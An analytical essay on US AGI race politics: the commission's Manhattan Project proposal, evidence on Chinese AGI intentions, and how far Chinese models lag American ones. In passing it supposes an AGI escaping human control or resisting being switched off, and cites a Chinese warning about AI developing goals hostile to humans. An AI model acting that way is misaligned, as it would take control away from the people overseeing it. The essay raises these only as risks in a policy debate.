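Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, attacked the recommendation on the day the commission published it, and called the evidence behind it threadbare. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified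 a large military buildup, but it turned out that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

Lovely also listed mistakes by the commission, which wrote of "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, called the company OpenAI "a closed model", and said that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text". These errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the draft, which is a poor sign in a body recommending a crash programme. But they have little bearing on whether the commission was right about what China was doing.

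The missing evidence is a more serious problem, although it doesn't prove that China isn't racing to build AGI, and Lovely did not say that it did. The commission exists to find out what China is doing, and it had staff who read Chinese documents. If good public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI had existed, the commission would very likely have cited it under the first recommendation. Some evidence might have been secret, since the commission puts certain findings from its briefings in a classified annex. But Helberg made his claim publicly and without qualification, and his colleagues later defended the programme on grounds that did not depend on secret information.

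### The commissioners' defence

Helberg also made a historical argument to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". This is a reason to think AGI would be valuable to whoever got it first. But it would be just as true if China had no interest in AGI, so it doesn't show that there is a race.

Kuiken and Schriver defended the proposal more fully in a February 2025 interview with Axios (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model that surprised many Americans. Kuiken said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought.

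This argument from precaution is better than Helberg's because it doesn't require anyone to know what Beijing intends. R1 also gave it some support, since a Chinese company had come closer to the American frontier than an estimated lag of one or two years would suggest. But R1 was evidence only of ability, and a company can build an excellent model without any national plan to reach AGI.

Kuiken wanted to act on the possibility of a Chinese breakthrough before there was proof of one. By the same reasoning, the government should also act on the possibility of losing control of AGI before there is proof of that, and a project designed for speed makes loss of control harder to guard against. To prioritize the Chinese threat, Kuiken would have to argue that a Chinese breakthrough was likelier, or worse, than the United States losing control of its own AGI.

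When Axios asked whether people could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the United States government had the capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". The question, however, was about a system that neither government controlled. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. Asked about regulation, Schriver said that the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to it in this field, but he was more concerned that the country might be complacent while China surged ahead. Both men left room for safety rules but treated them as something to deal with after the race had started.

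### How well the atomic bomb fits

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, begun in earnest in 1942 with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. It cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Kuiken defended the comparison by pointing out, correctly, that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both worked through contracts with industry. The chemical company DuPont, for instance, built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb.

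But those contractors all worked for one customer, the US Army, which decided what to build, kept it secret and owned the result. American AI companies, by contrast, compete for customers, staff and investors, and they were spending heavily before Washington offered them anything. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a member of the commission's staff, puts the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google on AI at no less than $350 billion in 2025. That one year of spending is roughly ten times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project. Nobody in the 1940s would have built the bomb without the government, but AGI already has plenty of private backers, so it is less clear what a federal programme would add.

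A Manhattan Project could have added control if the government had merged the leading companies' efforts into one. Its managers could then have stopped for a safety problem without an American rival overtaking them, though they would still have had foreign competitors to worry about. This may be the best safety argument for a real Manhattan Project, but the commission did not propose a merger. It wanted to fund several companies at once, which would leave them racing each other with public money.

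The people who built the bomb also knew what they were trying to make. By 1941 physicists had calculated roughly how much uranium an explosion would need, and a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed within seconds that the bomb worked. AGI has no such test, so a government could not easily tell when to end a crash programme. For example, people would disagree about whether a model counted as AGI if it outdid every living mathematician but could not manage a small shop, because it would meet only part of the commission's definition.

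A bomb also doesn't act by itself. Its makers feared that someone would use it or that it would go off by accident, not that it would resist being switched off. They still took the possibility of a global catastrophe seriously. When the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, Hans Bethe and others worked through the physics and concluded that it would not. They could do this because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for AGI, and the commission did not suggest that anyone should try before building it.

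The last difficulty is that the Manhattan Project's rival turned out to be far behind. Many scientists joined the project because they feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would get the bomb first. German scientists did work on nuclear energy, but in 1942 the German army gave up control of the research after concluding that it would not yield a weapon in time to affect the war. The scientists never even got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind Germany was. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

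A supporter of the commission can fairly reply that the Americans could not have known this in 1942, and that if they had guessed wrong, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs. Given what they knew then, starting was probably right. Continuing after 1944 is much harder to defend as a race against Germany, and by then the project had acquired other purposes, including the war with Japan. A government that begins an AGI programme because of China should expect something similar. If China turned out to be far behind, contracts, factories and careers would still depend on continuing the programme.

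The American government also knows far more about Chinese AI than it knew about German physics during the war. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, often with detailed technical papers. These show that China is a much closer rival than Germany was. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one widely used index in January 2026, at a quarter of the price. China could still have a hidden project, but anyone who claims it does should have more evidence than the fact that surprises happen.

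The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. China followed in 1964 after a national programme called Project 596, which the commission cited as an early example of China's drive for technological strength. An American crash programme for AGI could likewise persuade China to begin one, and naming it after a secret weapons programme would make that more likely than naming it after the moon landings.

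### What became of the proposal

Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In February 2025, Axios reported that it was largely occupied with a budget bill while commissioners circulated their report among legislators and officials. The closest it has come is a provision in the December 2025 defence authorization act, which requires the Pentagon to form a committee to study the path to AGI but does not pay companies to build it.

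The commission's priorities also changed. In 2024, AI was at the top of its list. Its November 2025 report made 28 recommendations, the first of which was a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission now looked mainly to quantum computing for a large technology initiative. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its claim that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

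In her March 2026 paper, Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasted it with what China calls "general AI". She wrote that the Chinese term refers to broadly capable systems, without equating them to human intelligence, and that Beijing's approach emphasizes goals such as more productive factories. She described a theory of AI leadership in which a country wins by getting AI adopted everywhere and improving it through use, without needing a single breakthrough model. Luong left open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it lacks chips. The staff paper does not commit the commissioners, but it describes China quite differently from the way Helberg did to Reuters.

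By November 2026, when the commission published its next report, Schriver was its chair and Kuiken its vice chair. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to models. The AI proposals reported in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) were mostly defensive. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to show that their sales did not use up manufacturing capacity America needed. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or systems that hold sensitive personal data.

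That second proposal resembles some of the heavier safety rules that people resist by pointing to China. The commissioners evidently think that outside evaluators can examine an advanced model and that a government can make its use conditional on the result. As with chip controls, they can consistently want this only for a rival's products, but they could not then oppose similar rules for American models by calling such testing impractical, and would have to argue instead that it takes too long.

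The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest the government has come to a Manhattan Project for AI. He described AI as a race for global technology dominance and compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs the mission. It inherited the wartime project's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Leading AI companies have signed agreements to take part, which gives the mission the partnership between government and industry that the commission wanted.

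Its purpose is different, however. The department is connecting its supercomputers to decades of federal scientific data to train AI models for research and build agents that can plan and run experiments. It hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Trump's order did not set AGI as a goal or give suppliers' AI orders a DX rating, and he could not provide new money without Congress. The mission might still bring AGI nearer, since the same computers could train more general models, and a system that does scientific research by itself would have much of what people mean by AGI. But most of what the department has promised, such as a better fusion reactor, would still be worth having if a safety test delayed it by a month or if China built one first.

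## Whether China is racing for the same goal

The United States and China are racing to AGI only if both are trying to build it, both mean roughly the same thing by it, and each is trying to build it before the other. If any of these conditions fails, the two countries could still be bitter rivals, but premise 1 would be false as stated.

### What would make it a race

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that most technologies have no finish line. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only slightly worse, whereas its invention of nuclear weapons left them with ordinary bombs. He expected AI to resemble the bomber in most scenarios, so a country two years behind would still have AI, though somewhat worse. Critics of the race metaphor added in Lawfare that first place is hard to keep because competitors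 quickly copy knowledge about AI.

Alexander allowed for one exception, a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. In that case there is a finish line, though nobody can say beforehand where it is. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on a forecast of how fast it will improve, and two governments with different forecasts would behave differently even if both wanted the best AI.

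Much of what people call the AI race is competition for users. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has defined winning as a world that runs on "the American technology stack", according to Transformer. China is doing well in this contest. Its companies let anyone download most of their leading models, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that cumulative downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on platforms such as Hugging Face. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for its customer service agent, and its chief executive praised Qwen as "fast and cheap". Beijing also wants to write the international rules for using AI, as Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes. These contests have no finish date, and a two-week safety test in California would hardly change which model is cheapest for a company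 like Airbnb.

### What Beijing has planned and paid for

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Senator Cruz appears to have been citing this plan's adoption target when he warned, as evidence of a race, that China meant to embed AI in 90 percent of its economy.

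The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides Chinese policy until 2030, says the state will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The phrase follows a list of other kinds of AI to encourage, such as agents and robots, and comes just before a call to develop general-purpose and industry-specific models side by side. The passage gives no date or sum of money for AGI, whereas China's 2017 AI plan set firmer targets, including a year for world leadership and a size for the industry. Luong pointed out that the Chinese term for AGI also does not imply human-level intelligence.

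Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. He saw the AI+ plan as a continuation of this approach. Before the September meeting between Trump and Xi, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials were focused on domestic use that they can "monitor and steer".

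Plans can conceal intentions, so the government's use of money and chips is better evidence of its goals. A serious state attempt at AGI would probably require a huge number of chips working together, and Transformer reports no concerted move in Beijing to centralize computing power. Private spending is also much smaller than in America. The four biggest American cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while Zhipu, one of China's best-known developers, had raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock-market listing. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government would be unlikely to do that if it thought AGI was two years away and would decide which country dominated the century. The decision makes more sense if Beijing wants to be independent of American suppliers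 in ten years.

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that spreading AI widely suits China's strengths, including a strong industrial base and plenty of specialized data.

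Both trace this strategy partly to a shortage of chips and capital. That weakens the evidence, because a country that lacks the means to race may still want to. If Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips, Beijing might well want to build the largest models first.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

The fullest argument against premise 1 is *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a book chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes it at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AGI could matter as much as the racers think. He also considers it plausible that AI could speed up AI research to the point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely, which is the strongest version of the race story.

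He objects that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He found that people in the West were almost alone in promoting the stronger versions of the story, which did not match how people in China talked about or developed AI. He wrote that the actual race to AGI was mostly between companies based in the United States.

To explain why the story spread, he notes that many of the people who tell it gain from it, through investment or looser regulation, and that some use the threat of Chinese dominance to push for policies that benefit them directly. These incentives help explain how a false belief could become popular in Washington, but they can't show that this belief is false.

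Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that leaders do not agree about what is at stake. Some will want to win a race to superintelligence. Others will think superintelligence is a fantasy but support many of the same measures to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different ideas of how destructive the weapons were. If he is right, Beijing could misread an American push for market share as a bid for permanent dominance, or the reverse.

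His last argument is that governments may create a real race by treating AI as too powerful for a rival to possess, because that gives them a reason to hurry and cut corners.

The argument about who is competing is the most important and the most likely to go out of date. In The Wire China on 14 September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. They concluded that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Within about ten days, the head of one of China's largest technology companies announced that he was aiming for something beyond AGI.

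### The evidence that China wants AGI

That executive, Wu Yongming of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu had already said they were pursuing AGI. In October 2025 Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rejected the idea that China cares only about applications. She told NBC News that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, though she said this interest was mainly found at smaller companies such as DeepSeek.

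By November 2026 Chinese companies had gone further. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". Self-improvement is the mechanism that could give the AI race a finish line. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seemed to have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

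The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the best case that the Chinese government is also pursuing AGI. It begins with China's 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI models and theory as a research subject. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted territory. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city promised to explore new paths toward AGI. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

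Jamestown's strongest point is that research and adoption support each other. Widespread use brings in money and public approval, which can sustain work on more general systems. The AI+ plan's focus on adoption therefore doesn't prove that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

But Jamestown often interprets documents as being about AGI when they do not mention it. It concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and the phrases it quotes from the AI+ plan are about foundation models and agents, which it calls "AGI-adjacent". The contests it cites in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for applications of general AI, which sounds more like useful software than superhuman intelligence. Even the Beijing institute may be pursuing AGI differently from OpenAI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks real AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

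CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* is blunter, and lists the national government among those in China that aim for AGI. The evidence supports this for parts of the state. There is less evidence that Beijing is determined to reach AGI before the Americans, and without that determination there is no race in the sense premise 1 requires.

Recent official talk of superintelligence has focused more on its dangers than on reaching it first. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a People's Daily commentator that safety should be the top priority. In mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential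 risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than policy. The article could also be bad news for those who hope to avoid a race, because an official who believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason both to fear it and to want to control it first.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. This is some evidence that Beijing sees AI as strategically valuable. Chinese authorities had also warned leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers,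 and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. In July Xi had also promoted open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), whereas a state racing in secret would probably stop its companies from giving away their best models.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but more cautiously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they found that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They did not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, though October's draft weakens that observation a little. They also noted that Washington had not raced consistently either, since it had let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China.

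The weaker version of premise 1, which requires only that Chinese companies be close behind American ones, is much better supported, since several Chinese companies say they want AGI. How much the United States would then lose by pausing depends on the size of its lead and on how much the Chinese companies' progress relies on American models.

### China's rules for its own developers

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass the government's security review and register the model with the internet regulator. This amounts to government approval before release, which is in form one of the heaviest kinds of safety rule. It would be an odd requirement if Beijing believed that a few months could decide everything. Earlier rules cover recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and since September 2025 companies have also had to label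 AI-generated content.

The registration rule does little about catastrophic risk, however. The regulator mainly wants to know whether a model will say something politically forbidden, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might still pass. The rule also exempts systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous model for its own use without registering it. These rules show that the government will accept delay for something it cares about, which so far has mostly been control of information.

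China has taken some steps on the more serious risks. A 2024 Party resolution called for a system to oversee AI security, and in February 2025 leading Chinese institutions set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The State Council began work on a general AI law in 2023, but China still had no such law in September 2025.

Chinese regulators also worry about holding their companies back. In their April 2023 draft of the chatbot rule, they wanted companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. In the final version, they asked only for effective steps to improve it, and told officials to give equal weight to development and security. This resembles the American complaint that rules slow innovation, but Chinese officials seem to make little public use of the corresponding argument about rivalry, that China must drop its safety rules because America would otherwise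 win. Xi came closest in his Politburo speech of April 2025, when he called for China to win the advantage, but in the same session he warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", as Abiri records. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the Chinese usually present governance and development as two sides of the same coin.

People in China who want stronger AI safeguards appear to face the same argument in reverse, with competition with the United States given as a reason not to adopt them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for those trying to argue for guardrails in China.

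### The missile gap

Garrison Lovely compared the claim that China is racing to AGI to the missile gap, which shows how far a country can go on a mistaken belief about its rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and the Navy did. Spy plane photographs made President Eisenhower doubt there was a gap, but he would not reveal the flights to prove it, even while Kennedy was campaigning on the issue.

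In September 1961, American intelligence agencies used pictures from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was lower still. Kennedy's government kept building anyway and settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of intercontinental ones, and brought the world close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles so fast that by the early 1970s it had more than the United States.

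According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

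The comparison has limits. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by pretending to be ahead, while Beijing has not announced any crash programme for AGI. Chinese AI is also a good deal stronger than the Soviet missile force was in 1961, as anyone can check by downloading the models. Satellites could correct the missile gap error by showing what weapons the Soviets had, but they cannot show whether Beijing wants to race to AGI. American officials may have to infer that from chips, budgets and secrecy, and Beijing could change its mind before any of those changed.

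### How talk of a race could start one

The Soviet buildup suggests how premise 1 could become true even if it is false now. American officials might announce a race and act on it. Chinese officials who want a bigger AGI programme could then quote them to win the argument against colleagues who favor caution. If Beijing then concentrated its chips and restricted publication, Washington would take this as proof that it had been right.

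Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that talk of a race is already deepening mistrust between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced that AGI was coming. He thought it could be dangerous if China became convinced late, because a country that starts later has to do more to catch up. It might steal models, take risks with safety or threaten the leader's data centres. In the essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern grants that America could easily win a race that only it is running, but asks what America would do with a lead of a year or two once it had provoked China into catching up.

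If OpenAI or Anthropic came close to superintelligence, Beijing would have a powerful reason to respond even if nobody in Washington had ever called it a race. Xi wanted world leadership in AI before most American officials had said anything about AGI, and he probably learned more about American intentions from the 2022 chip controls than from any speech. What American officials say can still affect how early China responds and whether it sees safety rules as a weakness. On both points, the guardrail advocates in Shanghai would have an easier job if the Action Plan had opened differently.

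## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Chinese companies could overtake American ones without any national plan to reach AGI. If they are only a few months behind, a safety rule that delays American developers for longer than that would end the American lead. Premise 2 is that safety rules would have this effect. Testing it requires knowing how long the lead is and how long each kind of rule would delay American developers, and people disagree about both.

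### How far behind Chinese models are

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American ones are closed. Analysts therefore often estimate the American lead by checking how long open-weight models take to reach the scores of closed ones. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its developer published the weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

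The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. On this measure, the American lead grows by a day every day and drops when a Chinese company releases a better model, so the result can change by a month depending on when it is measured.

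The lead is longer in hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was the best open-weight model at cyberattacks and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, which published that finding, lists several others in *Open-weight models*, including a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025.

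In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) reported that it performed well below the best American models. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

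CAISI did not express those results as a lag in months, but it has done so for other Chinese models. In the spring of 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. That is a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking, the reverse of the pattern Epoch AI found.

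All these figures fall short of the year that President Trump claimed in September 2026.

### Why the measures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers may train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar problems.

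Old tests also distort the comparison. Once all the leading models do well on a test, their scores no longer show which is better, and the gap between American and Chinese models seems to close. To correct for this, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, set the best score of each era to 100 and rated the other models against it. DeepSeek V3 still came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, so the gap really was small for a while.

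A model may also score low in hacking because its developer chose to limit that ability. Moonshot deliberately limited its upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks when it launched the model in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Measuring only hacking would then underestimate what the company can do. CAISI's overall hacking estimate for K3 was uncertain because it came from a single benchmark.

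The largest uncertainty comes from models that companies have not released. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The real lead is longer than any of these estimates if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and shorter if Chinese companies hold back for longer. Three months is a reasonable low figure for the lead when comparing it with the delay from a rule, and seven months is a fairly high one.

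UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models and put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These ranges overlap, but they suggest that the lead in hacking has shrunk. Epoch AI's general figures suggest a slight increase in the lead, so there is no firm trend to project forward.

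### Sacks's case for the premise

David Sacks has argued most persistently that approval rules would cost the United States its lead. In August 2026 he said that any regulatory agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, issues driving licences and is a common American example of slow government. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and said they would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

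The worry about queues is serious because waiting for a test can take far longer than the test itself. Suppose an agency can test one model a month and developers submit two. The backlog grows by one model every month, so after half a year a new model has to wait six months for a test that takes one. Congress could pay for more testers, or set a deadline after which the developer may go ahead. But an understaffed agency might meet the deadline by testing carelessly, or by rejecting models it has not had time to check.

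Sacks's best evidence had come a month earlier, on 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the parts of websites that users see, in a test by Arena, which asks people to choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American executives and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

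The next day Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added in the post, which Axios reproduced in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks preferred what he called permissionless innovation, with measures against particular risks.

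Kimi K3 had not erased the American lead. Raschka puts it 95 days behind when its weights came out, and it scored well below the best American models in CAISI's hacking tests. But Sacks's argument did not depend on the lead having vanished. A two-month delay takes a sixth of a twelve-month lead and two thirds of a three-month one, so the same rule uses up a larger share of the lead as China catches up. A law can also stay in force after the lead it was designed for has shrunk. If Congress had designed an approval process in 2025 for an eight-month lead, the process would still have been in place when the lead was three months.

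### Whether regulation explains the shrinking lead

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Sacks in *An open letter to David Sacks*. He agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that America had too much regulation of AI. He accepted the government testers' findings but objected to the lesson Sacks drew from them.

The dates support Marcus. When Moonshot released K3, American developers did not need any agency's approval to release a model, so an approval requirement cannot explain how Moonshot caught up. The approval process that Sacks attacked was a proposal, and Trump's June order had kept government review voluntary. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but it mainly requires documents and reports. The clearest case of a government delay was the brief ban on two Anthropic models in June.

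However, Sacks was predicting what approval requirements would do, and the fact that none exist doesn't refute him. Although Kimi K3 is good evidence of the size of the lead, it provides almost none about how a rule would affect it.

Kahn questions whether safety rules would handicap only the United States. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and America won the Cold War while strictly regulating how companies made and moved nuclear material. The Chinese rules don't seem to take much time from anyone training a frontier model, so that example is only a partial reply to Sacks. The nuclear comparison is better because it concerns a dangerous technology and a real rival, but Chinese companies release new AI models every few months for anyone to download, and the Soviet Union did nothing similar with its nuclear weapons.

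Two of the three assumptions that Abiri attacks bear on premise 2. One is that a country can hold a durable lead in AI. Abiri rejects this because AI spreads too fast, and he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two in thirteen months. This is a good reason to doubt that hurrying would secure a lasting advantage. But it also lends some support to premise 2, because a country that is only months ahead can lose its lead through a delay of months.

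Abiri disputes the assumption that oversight causes serious delay, writing that companies find well-designed governance streamlines their work, that investors favor regulated markets, and that unclear liability paralyzes people more than clear rules do. These claims could all be true of a bank deciding whether to buy an AI system, but they are weaker evidence about a company that has finished a model and must complete regulatory paperwork while a rival hurries to compete.

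### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act cost

Scott Alexander has tried to put a number on the delay. He looked at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on catastrophic risk, together with a proposed federal law. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he lists what they have in common:

- The largest companies disclose the document that sets out what their models may and may not do.
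- They write a safety policy and publish it.
- They do not punish employees who report violations of it.
- They check whether their models could help someone hack critical infrastructure, build biological weapons or cause mass death in some other way.
- They tell the government if the answer is yes, or if something of the kind happens during testing.

Nothing on this list makes a company wait for permission. Most of the deadlines instead limit how long the company can take to act. For example, California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives it 72 hours.

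Alexander estimated the cost from the budgets of two nonprofits that already run such tests, METR at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research at about $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he guessed OpenAI might spend $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People who worked at AI companies told him most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 percent instead. He added another 1 percent for the next round of demands, which he thought would be outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

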